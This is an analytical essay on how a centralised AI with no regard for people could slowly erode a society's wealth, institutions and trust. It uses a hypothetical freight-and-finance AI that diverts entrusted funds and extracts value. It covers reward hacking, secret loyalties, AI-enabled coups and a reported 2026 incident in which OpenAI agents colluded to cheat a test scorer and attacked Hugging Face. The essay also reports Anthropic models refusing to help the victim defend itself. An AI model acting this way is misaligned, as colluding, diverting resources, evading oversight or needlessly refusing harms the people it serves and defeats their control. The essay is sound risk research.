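# How a centralised AI with no loyalty to humans could drain a society's economic and social resources

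## The argument in outline

A centralised AI is one AI system, or many copies or systems acting under one decision process, that controls a large share of a society's decisions on production, spending or administration. Such a system could keep running the economy while giving no weight to people's welfare, and over years use up what they depend on: their wealth, the institutions through which they cooperate, and their trust in one another. This danger is slower than the sudden seizure of power described in most writing on the dangers of such systems. No AI system holds a position like this today, and the case for worrying about one is mostly conditional reasoning, with some support from economic models and experiments on much smaller systems.

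No standard source sets out the whole argument. Philosophers of AI risk explain why an AI might seek resources. Economists model an AI that preys on people or misuses what they entrust to it, drawing on older work about human rulers. The rest comes from writing on the slow loss of human influence and from research on institutions and trust. Some of these contributors would dispute the conclusion. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, modelled an AI far stronger than humanity to show that catastrophe is not inevitable. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled firms and their AI systems and found fairly little misuse of resources in the central case. That finding is tentative because the numbers for the central case came from asking AI models for plausible values.

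### A running example and six premises

A hypothetical middle-sized country has, over fifteen years, put one AI system in charge of its logistics, its public procurement and much of its finance. The system, called the freight AI here, books freight, chooses suppliers, sets credit limits and moves the state's cash. Ministers handed over each job because the system did it better and more cheaply than the people before it. Its developers had trained it on a score for how closely its model of the freight network predicted real deliveries, and it came to pursue that score as its goal. It keeps making the model more exact, to decimal places that nobody can use. This takes ever more computing, which requires electricity, chips, land, cooling water and engineers. The freight AI is not hostile to anyone, but its goal takes no account of whether the lorries carry insulin or gravel, or whether anyone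 can afford the load.

For this country to end up ruined in the way the argument describes, six things have to be true.

1. One AI controls a large share of the society's decisions.
2. It gives human welfare no weight.
3. Resources that people hold or depend on serve its goal.
4. It gains more by taking them gradually than by trading fairly or by seizing everything at once.
5. People fail to notice, or fail to stop it.
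6. The losses pass a point from which the society cannot recover.

The form follows the best-known argument about power-seeking AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went in six steps from the feasibility of powerful planning systems by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith gave each step a rough probability on the assumption that the earlier steps held, and came out at about 5 per cent overall, a figure that had risen above 10 per cent by May 2022. The arithmetic of such chains is unforgiving. If each of the six premises above had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about 26 per cent; at 50 per cent each, it would have less than 2. (These numbers only illustrate the multiplication. They are not estimates.)

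The outcome can still be bad if a premise is false. If the losses are reversible, the country still suffers years of decline before it rebuilds. If the fourth premise fails because the AI does better by trading fairly, people are left reasonably well off, but if the AI does better by taking everything, they end up worse off than the argument predicts, and sooner.

### Agents, goals and misalignment

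The freight AI is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as buying, writing code or giving instructions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) adds that an agent has beliefs about the world and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. A language model that only answers questions hardly counts as an agent on its own. It becomes part of one when developers embed it in a larger program that takes an objective from a user, gets a plan from the model, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. A "goal" here is whatever the system's choices steer towards, whether or not the system feels anything about it.

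An agent is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Definitions vary (some writers apply the word to goals, others to behaviour), and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that they are easy to meet. For example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The second premise requires a far stronger form of misalignment, in which the system places zero weight on human welfare. Thompson's model defines misalignment as this zero weight, whereas Thorstad argues that someone has to show it could arise.

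Two of the usual explanations for why an AI might lack loyalty to humans start from training. The first is that developers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something measurable that tends to go with it, and the system learns to raise the measure by other means. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a 2016 case in which OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit three targets repeatedly, and it outscored a proper racer without finishing the course. The second explanation is that an AI can learn a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but not in new situations. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to hoard keys and ignore the chests once keys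 were plentiful. Hendrycks and colleagues add a more speculative possibility, that an agent that starts out loyal could pick up a new goal later, as people do when they come to want money for its own sake.

Thorstad thinks the boat and key examples can't be extrapolated very far to a system that runs a treasury, because they involved simple systems, and a model trained on a large part of human writing understands much better what people mean. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, the language model GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence, but it is limited, because Hendrycks and colleagues had already observed that sociopaths understand morality too, and a good answer in a chat does not reveal much about what a system will do with a budget.

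Direct tests have not settled the matter. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, and they stated that the phrase is not a probability. Much of the evidence came from artificial settings, and none of the studies scored highly on how well its results would carry over to real use. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it omits newer systems now in use.

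### Why so many goals lead to the same resources

The third premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to find the same things useful. The standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Thompson's version needs zinc, which humans own. An AI whose goal was an ever more exact freight model would need electricity and chips instead, but people own or need those too. Both AIs would benefit from having money and from not being switched off. An observer who didn't know a system's final goal could still make a fair guess at some of what it would try to acquire.

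Thorstad's main objection is that this idea, as people commonly use it, conflates three claims. The first is that resources and power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue them, and the third is that agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law also matter.

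A defender of the six premises can answer that the second one already rules out those scruples. That is fair, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on that premise, and there is little evidence that an AI would give people's interests no weight at all. A slow drain does, however, require less indifference at each step than a massacre or a coup would. An agent with a faint regard for people might balk at a single act that would ruin a million of them, yet still add half a per cent to every freight charge this year and again the next.

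Tarsney's work bears on the first and third premises. Tarsney models an agent as a maximiser of expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) moving through a tree of choices and chance events, and examines what the agent would be more likely than not to pursue if its utility function were drawn at random. Power is useful in this sense. In many situations, however, nobody can rank the agent's options by how much power they give without knowing the agent's goals, so the idea has no predictive value there. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Few agents are in that position, but a system that already moves a country's goods and money is much closer to it than a coding assistant is.

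### What a society can lose, and by what routes

The argument concerns three kinds of resource. Economic resources include income, savings, land, energy and equipment. Institutional resources are the lasting sets of rules and roles through which people cooperate, such as courts, tax offices and universities. Social resources are people's readiness to rely on others without checking each time, and the shared knowledge that goes with it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) covers a similar list in its worst case, where AI concentrates the global economy, breaks democratic institutions and tears the social fabric, but it attributes the harm to the human elites who control the AI.

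All of these are stocks, and a stock changes according to a simple rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock + renewal − losses

Erosion means that losses exceed renewal year after year, even if only slightly. A stock that loses 3 per cent a year and renews 2 per cent halves in about 69 years, without ever falling sharply enough to make news. Renewal also depends on what is left, since experienced judges train new judges and honest dealing is easier to keep up where most people deal honestly. This is why, as the sixth premise states, a stock that falls below some level may go on shrinking even after the original cause has stopped. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set a comparable bar for "loss of control", using the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that experts disagree about how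 likely such cases are.

The freight AI could deplete these stocks in four ways. The simplest is extraction, which means taking what people produce or own without giving equal value in return. The half per cent on freight charges is extraction because hauliers have no other way to book a load and get nothing for the extra money. Diversion is the use of entrusted resources for something their owner did not authorise. In Pinter's model of diversion, AI agents shift part of a firm's computing capacity away from the work its owners intended. In the example, the state pays for a data centre listed in the procurement records as emergency backup, and the freight AI fills it with model runs.

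The AI can also outbid people for scarce inputs, even while dealing honestly. It pays the market price for electricity and for flat land near the ports, but its bids raise prices until households and bakeries can no longer afford what they used to buy. The last route is damage as a side effect. In Pinter's model of this, more diversion across the economy raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as an example of one firm's AI agents imposing costs on other firms.

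The three kinds of resource are not all lost by the same routes. Money and land can be lost by any of them. An AI can divert a tax office's budget or hire away its best analysts, but it can also cripple the office unintentionally by cancelling audits that slow down payments. An AI cannot spend trust on chips, so trust is mostly lost as a side effect. *AI as a civilizational risk* describes a similar effect from scams, spam and fake reviews, which drown genuine information in noise and lower real output in the process.

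Official statistics might not help people much in noticing the drain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the term *Hollow Economy* for a state of explosive measured activity with little human control, where agents use up real resources to satisfy measurable targets and miss what people meant by them. Having a second AI check the first is a poor remedy if both have the same blind spots. Bengio and colleagues report a related difficulty with tests before release, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios tend to leave out public resistance and every other feedback that would slow the decline. This objection has force against the fifth premise, because hauliers who pay more every year and auditors who lose their jobs will complain, and the premise needs a reason why none of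 this changes anything.

### Neighbouring threats

In a sudden takeover, AI seizes decisive control in a short, deliberate move, whereas each step the freight AI takes could pass for ordinary management. Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step. It can happen without any AI planning it and without a single AI in charge. A human leader who uses a loyal AI to seize power is the opposite problem from an AI without loyalties. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two as a dilemma, because an AI that faithfully serves human goals may give the people who direct it more power than anyone can safely hold.

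These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI or the concentration of power in a few human hands. The freight AI fits the first case. Its history also resembles a scenario described by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which people gradually cede control to AIs that start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later, when it may be too late to take back the automated operations.

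Uuk and colleagues distinguish between passive and active loss of control. Loss of control is passive when people delegate important decisions, out of competitive pressure or trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. It is active when an AI gets around or opposes human oversight. The freight AI gained its position through passive loss of control, which it then actively exploits. Their review excluded passive loss of control, so its 19 studies are relevant to what such a system might do with a country's logistics and finance, but hardly to how it would come to run them.

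## What makes an AI centralised, and whether erosion needs a centre

The ministers in the running example handed over freight, procurement and finance one at a time, and they could have given each to a different system. The freight AI counts as centralised because a single process now makes the decisions for all three. Suppose the part that handles procurement would pay a chipmaker early, while the part that handles cash would hold the money until the end of the quarter. The system, rather than a minister or a market, resolves the conflict by working out which choice does more for its model of the freight network, and both parts act on the result.

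### Who decides

Whether an AI is centralised depends on whether its actions serve a single set of aims, not on who owns it, who built it or how many copies are running. The freight AI would be equally centralised whether the state owned it or a million pensioners did through their funds, as long as the owners never overruled it. If one company built every AI model in a country but thousands of people with different aims directed them, the models would not be centralised. Copies of an AI can work against each other even when there are only two, and can carry out one plan when there are forty thousand.

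In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use a story set in 2030 to show why AIs are hard to count. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The number of AIs responsible can be counted in several ways. Arbel and colleagues distinguish the question of which human is behind an action from "thick" identity, meaning which AI entities together make up one actor with stable, coherent goals. They point out that a cluster of copies may share a goal, have competing goals or show a mix of the two. An AI is centralised when it is one actor in this sense and controls a large share of a society's decisions.

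The most extreme case of centralisation is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be an AI or a world government. The freight AI falls far short of this, because it runs only part of one country, which has neighbours and a parliament that can still pass laws. For the argument about erosion to hold, an AI needs only enough control that people cannot easily avoid it.

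Ten thousand rival firms could all use copies of the same model without creating a centralised AI, as long as each copy works for its own firm. The copy that buys diesel for one haulier tries to get a better price than a rival's copy, and a customer whom one firm turns away can try another. But this arrangement is fragile, because the copies have the same blind spots and their maker can alter all of them with one update. If training has also given them a common goal that they put ahead of their firms' interests, the country has a centralised AI without people realising it. The sign would be copies that pass up gains for their own firms to serve that goal.

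Suppose that models from three different companies run freight, procurement and finance, and that they collude. The lending system refuses credit to any haulier who complains about freight charges, and the procurement system drops suppliers who help the complainers. This arrangement is centralised to the extent that the models keep colluding. Human cartels often break up because, although firms gain by fixing prices together, each would gain more by quietly undercutting the others. AIs with different goals would face the same temptation. If they shared a goal, or if none of them could profitably leave, a haulier could not distinguish them from a single decision process.

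The remaining case is a company that runs five thousand AI agents under a board of seven people. The directors set the aims, read accounts they can follow, and sometimes reject the agents' proposals. The company may be powerful, but it is not a centralised AI, because people make the decisions. This holds only if the directors exercise real control, which the minutes of their meetings might not show. If they approve everything because only the agents can explain the proposals, the agents are in effect making the decisions, even though the reporting structure is unchanged. A better check than the minutes is to find a proposal the board rejected and see whether it stayed rejected.

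### What could concentrate control

One possible cause is economies of scale. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. If C is the cost of producing a given quantity, and two firms would otherwise produce Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is:

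C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

AI seems prone to monopoly because a company pays an enormous sum once to train a model and very little each time someone asks it a question. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. User data might add to this concentration, because the developer of a popular model collects more data, uses it to improve the model, and so attracts more users.

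Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that what matters is the size of the training cost compared with the market. Their rough figures are $1 billion to train a leading model, $5 billion to run it for its users and more than $10 billion in revenue. One firm would then spend $6 billion, and two firms sharing the same customers would spend $7 billion between them. By the formula this is still a natural monopoly, since one firm saves the cost of a second training run. But the second run adds only about 17 per cent to the total cost, and the revenue could cover it. If the two products were identical, a price war could still stop either firm from recovering its training costs. Goldstein and Salib answer that the products differ. One may solve maths problems that the other cannot, while the other writes better code, and customers may pay for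 both.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument concerns what they call fast-following. Training the best model in the world costs much more than training one that would have been the best six months earlier, for two reasons. First, better training methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI, whom they cite, estimate that this cost halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million two years later. Second, ability rises very slowly with computing power, so the last small improvement at the frontier accounts for most of the expense. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million on GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million in late 2024. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research behind the model,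 but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having more users gives a company better data and therefore better models. Companies now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Progress then depends on engineers who can build good problems and practice environments, and hardly at all on how many users a company has. Recent history fits their account fairly well. Google looked like the natural monopolist in 2017, when its researchers invented the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Four companies have each had a plausible claim to the best model within a span of about three years. Goldstein and Salib add that the studies predicting monopoly predate both cheap followers and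 the shift to reinforcement learning.

This is a good reason to doubt that one company will monopolise the sale of models, but a weaker reason to doubt that control will be centralised, partly because it leaves out the markets for chips and cloud computing, which Goldstein and Salib accept look more concentrated. A lag of six months is also less reassuring where changing supplier is hard. A cheap rival model would not help the country in the example if the freight AI held all the records, passwords and working contracts that a replacement would need.

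More important, a company can direct a great deal of activity without having any power over prices. Goldstein and Salib themselves imagine a future in which world output reaches $672 trillion by 2045 and four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of it. Each company takes in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds its profits to 1 per cent. They describe these companies as immensely powerful despite the thin margins. If one AI made the decisions inside such a company, customers would pay a fair price for services they did not direct.

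The other commonly suggested cause is a feedback loop between wealth and capable agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents bargain for people. It cites preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A small advantage per deal could add up quickly, because agents can strike far more deals than people can. Those who gained could then afford better agents and more computing power, and gain more. If, for example, one fortune grows by 6 per cent a year and another by 4, the ratio between them doubles in about 36 years. If the richer side's advantage itself grows with its wealth, the ratio doubles sooner.

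Fast-following would weaken this loop by giving everyone access to nearly equal agents, although rich users could still run more of them for longer. Even at full strength, the loop makes some people richer than others, but it produces a centralised AI only if the winners leave decisions about how to use their wealth to a common system.

A government can also create a centre by appointing one. The freight AI never had to beat its rivals in an open market, because ministers gave it the work. Some remedies for monopoly might also encourage centralisation. Goldstein and Salib oppose regulating AI companies as utilities, a system in which a government allows, or even encourages, one firm to dominate and then controls its price and quality. They argue that this would slow innovation. It would also leave a single supplier in place. Competition among model makers therefore gives some protection against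 a centralised AI, but it gives the least when the state is the customer.

### Whether copies would act as one

Copies of the same model might not cooperate, so a single supplier does not guarantee a single decision process. Whether they cooperate depends largely on what their goal refers to. If every copy of the freight AI has the goal of making the national freight model as exact as possible, the copies rank outcomes the same way and have little reason to compete. If each copy's goal is to make the model of its own port exact, the copies at the northern and southern ports will compete for the same chips, although their code is identical. Copies can also diverge as they receive different instructions and build up different memories.

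Control over resources could bring an AI's diverging copies back together. Arbel and colleagues propose a kind of corporation that humans would own and AIs would run, with a secure digital certificate needed for every transaction. They expect the AI managers to share that certificate only with AIs whose goals match their own, since a wrong choice could lose the corporation's money and computing power. Corporations whose managers chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. The proposal, which nobody has tested, aims to make AIs answerable to the law. But the same reasoning suggests that an AI in charge of a treasury would have a motive to keep its copies' goals the same as its own, or to shut out copies whose goals had changed.

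A large incident in July 2026 bears on this reasoning. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they cooperated. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they knew this was outside their task.

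Some of METR's findings look like a centre forming. The agents were copies that nobody had organised, but they organised themselves within days. One agent handed out around a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others passed parts of those assignments on. The agents developed conventions for holding, vetoing and claiming work. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments, because the results would help the rest.

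Several features of the incident may limit how far it carries over to a country's economy. The agents had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and one general method of cheating would have helped them all. Recruiters for the risky experiments looked for agents that were nearly out of budget, so the volunteers often had little left to lose. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. An OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of their behaviour. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so the incident gives no evidence of a common goal that lasts for years.

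It is also weak evidence of collusion between different companies' models. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. The investigators had six days on site and could not question the main model. They relied heavily on other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warned that these copies made errors and might have slanted the analysis. The main numbers are fairly reliable, because METR checked a sample of the messages against the agents' records, but the explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain. A better test for the freight AI would be a case in which cutting one copy's computing power clearly served the common goal and that copy could resist.

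### Erosion without a centre

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their society, and eventually the means to live, with no central AI involved. They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike, boycott and take other deliberate action, but mostly because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. A state that needs workers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them alive and fairly cooperative, whatever its rulers think of them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. It weakens if AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

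In the economy, wages tie production to what people want. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of output for over a century. People earn money by producing things, and what they spend it on guides what firms produce next. A shopper can buy a cup of coffee because growers, shippers and baristas are paid to supply it, and because the shopper earns a wage too. If AI replaces labour, most of that income stops, and what people want has much less influence on what firms produce.

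Individual firms could hardly refuse to take part, because a firm that kept people in every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make replacing people more necessary as well as more likely. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation is partial and then collapse before it is complete, so good pay in the early years would be little guide to later pay. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks rich.

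Their account of culture, which covers beliefs and customs as well as art and media, borrows from evolution. Ideas compete, and until now they have spread only through people. Recipes and methods of settling disputes survive partly because they are useful to those who pass them on. Harmful creeds spread too, but a creed that ruins its community loses the people who would spread it. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, an idea can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

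Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows at most the beginning of such a process.

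States have depended on people for taxes, administration and force. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable too. Police and soldiers also limit what any government can do, even a dictatorship, because they can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. Automated forces would remove that limit. Elections might continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones.

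These systems can correct one another, as when governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influence works equally well in the other direction. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people can likewise use its profits to lobby for weaker rules and make the replacement seem normal, then earn more under the new rules.

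Fixing one system can also shift the weakness to another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. If the state controls AI-made media to protect its citizens, it gains power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct power limits the state but makes it more vulnerable to beliefs they have absorbed from a damaged culture. Companies, governments and individuals all have their own reasons to adopt AI, so the economy, the state and culture come under pressure at the same time without anyone planning it.

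The argument strongly challenges the assumption that loyal AIs would be enough to keep people safe. It rests on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, with no estimate of how fast any of this would happen. The comparison with oil states is the most useful but also the easiest to dispute, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Much also depends on how completely AI replaces people, since those who still did even a few essential jobs could threaten to stop. Critics add that gradual scenarios underrate public resistance. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues show that erosion in general does not require the argument's first premise, that one AI controls a large share of decisions, although the kind of erosion the freight AI would cause does.

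### What a centre adds

A second country might have ten competing freight AIs, each loyal to the company that owns it. Over several decades, the country could lose its dispatchers, its wage taxes and most of its public influence over transport, roughly as Kulveit and colleagues describe. But its losses would serve different ends. Some companies would want cheap electricity while others would sell it at a high price, and many would still make money by giving people what they wanted. In the first country, the freight AI puts anything it can spare into computing for its model, whether the money would otherwise have gone to a hospital or a railway.

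With a centre, erosion can also begin before AI has replaced most workers. In the diffuse version, people lose influence over the economy because it no longer depends on their work. The freight AI could drain a country where most people still had jobs, because it controls what they pay to move goods, who gets credit and where public money goes. It might need their labour for years. Having a job would protect them only if they could also refuse to work on the AI's terms, and a haulier who refused would get no loads.

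Coordination makes the drain harder to fight. The freight AI can lower its charges in a region where a newspaper has started asking questions and recover the money where it faces less scrutiny. Ten rivals would struggle to keep up such a policy, because any of them could win customers by charging less. Rivals also let people switch providers and compare prices, although competition between AIs protects people only under certain conditions. With one system in charge, customers have no competing quotation that would let them see that the extra half per cent is unnecessary.

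The country with a single AI is better placed in one respect, because its parliament can identify the system responsible, order an audit, and cut off its access to the state's money. The country with ten AIs has no equivalent step, because each company that cuts back on automation loses business to its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

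That advantage lasts only while the country can manage without the system for a time, since switching off the freight AI would stop deliveries of insulin as well as gravel. If the ministries had kept enough dispatchers, buyers and treasury clerks to run a poor service for three months, parliament could switch the AI off and look for a replacement. Otherwise, parliament would have to leave it running while others learned the work, which would give the AI time to respond.

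## What it means for an AI to have no human loyalties

How the freight AI would use that time depends on how much weight it gives to people. Human loyalty here means a disposition to serve a particular person, group or humanity even when this costs the AI something by its own goal. A formula makes this more exact. Suppose the AI always picks the action with the highest value of

G + λW

where G is success at the AI's own goal, W is the welfare of some group of people, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the weight the AI puts on that welfare. For the freight AI, G is the exactness of its model. λ works like an exchange rate, because the AI will give up as much as λ units of G to make the group one unit better off.

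Loyalties to a leader, to a user and to humanity differ in whose welfare W includes. Suppose diesel runs short in the week before an election. An AI loyal to the prime minister sends it to the districts whose votes she needs, while one loyal to the haulier who is using it fills that haulier's tanks first. An AI loyal to everyone would probably supply the hospitals first. The freight AI has no loyalties, so λ is zero no matter whose welfare W includes (Thompson's model also starts with λ at zero). It sends the diesel wherever the resulting deliveries will improve its model most, so whether a hospital gets its insulin depends on how much the AI can learn from deliveries on that route.

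An AI with a λ of zero is indifferent to people, while one with a negative λ is hostile and would sacrifice some of its own goal to hurt them. An indifferent AI acts against people when they own something it can use or get in the way of its goal. It would leave alone a mountain village with no useful land and no spare electricity, whereas a hostile AI would use some of its resources to ruin the village. But the indifferent AI would not clear snow from the village's roads either. Much of the harm it did would be neglect of this kind, with no hostile act for anyone to discover.

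### When draining people is profitable and safe

The formula is a simplification, and some systems are hard to classify with it. It helps to ask what such a system would do once it could profit from draining people's resources without risk to itself.

An AI that obeys the law but cares for no one would maximise G only by legal means. It would not forge an invoice even if it were certain that nobody would ever check, which makes it safer than an AI that obeys only to avoid punishment. But it would still use any legal means of increasing G, even if it harmed people. In the example country, no statute stops it from adding half a per cent to freight charges or buying up the flat land near the ports. It also has a reason to get any law that restricts it changed, and it will lobby for this if lobbying is legal. People's safety therefore depends on legislators anticipating each harmful loophole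 before the AI finds it.

An AI that follows rules can also fail people by refusing to help them. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight back, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Caution about hacking is generally sensible, but here it kept Anthropic's models from helping the victim.

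An AI that serves its users well only while that is profitable has no loyalty to them. It chooses between serving users and draining them according to which earns more. As long as users can take their business elsewhere, good service usually earns more, and the AI may behave exactly as a loyal one would. Once they can't leave, draining them earns more, so the AI's behaviour changes even though its goal has not. The hauliers could therefore infer very little from ten years of excellent service about how the AI would treat them in the eleventh.

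A very small positive λ is more interesting, because it might protect people quite well. Suppose that every doubling of the AI's resources adds the same amount to G, and every doubling of people's resources adds the same amount to W. If the AI keeps an amount a and leaves people x, out of a total of R, it maximises

ln a + λ ln x, where a + x = R

It stops taking when one more pound would add no more to G than λ times the welfare it would cost, which happens when 1/a = λ/x. People's share of the total is then

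x/R = λ/(1 + λ)

If λ is 1, people keep half. If λ is 0.01, they keep just under 1 per cent, which would ruin them in today's economy but would be about what they have now in an economy a hundred times larger. Slight concern for people could therefore be enough to give them a comfortable life, provided that the economy grew before the AI took its share. The result also depends on the AI gaining less from each extra pound. That is plausible for the freight AI, since each further decimal place takes more computing than the last. If every pound improved its model equally, the AI would leave people a fixed sum set by λ, however rich the country became.

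For the same reason, an AI with a faint regard for people could be unwilling to ruin them and still raise freight charges a little every year. Losing a pound does little harm to a prosperous haulier, and the AI gains a pound's worth of computing.

### Why rulers have needed people who could refuse

Many human rulers have cared little or not at all about most of their subjects. As Kulveit and colleagues also argue, these rulers were limited in part by their need for soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize power with AI, describes human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power. In mature democracies, this check mostly works by deterring coups before anyone attempts them. Soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal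 too, so a general planning a coup could not count on a following.

A leader's orders normally pass through many people who each care to some degree about somebody else, such as a neighbour or a cousin on the other side of the barricade. Forethought argues that AI labour would remove these people from the chain. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with systems that do not refuse. The leader could also replace any remaining workers who went on strike in protest, and eventually the allies who had helped with the coup. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

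Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. Forethought expects that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such systems, if they were as efficient as the human brain. These are forecasts, and the argument about soldiers also depends on robots that can do a soldier's work. The freight AI needs much less, because it doesn't have to take a parliament by force. The people who could have obstructed it were mostly clerks who approved payments and dispatchers who assigned loads, and their jobs were among the first to be cut.

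Forethought describes two kinds of loyalty that could make AI labour dangerous. One is singular loyalty, where a system serves one person or a small group, so λ is large for them and close to zero for everybody else. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because there would be pressure to make military and government systems follow the law. But leaders would have reasons to push for it, and they could use a crisis as an excuse to hurry. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots whose makers trained them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders.

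An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company who has already replaced staff with obedient AI systems. That person could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could then build it into the next, until an army or ministry bought a model that had it. Forethought accepts that this would be very hard with the AI of 2025, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception would be easy to discover. The danger grows if AI takes over AI research and fewer people are there to notice. Detection may improve too, though auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are checking.

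Forethought's remedies include audits for secret loyalties, several independent suppliers for critical government systems, and AI that sometimes refuses orders even when a military leader insists they are legal. The last remedy would make refusal possible again, but its reliability would depend on how developers had trained the AI. Forethought expects that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgments. Doubts about the AI's loyalties would give them another reason to be reluctant, because an AI that can refuse a general's illegal order could also refuse a legal order from parliament to shut down.

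### When no human stands at the top

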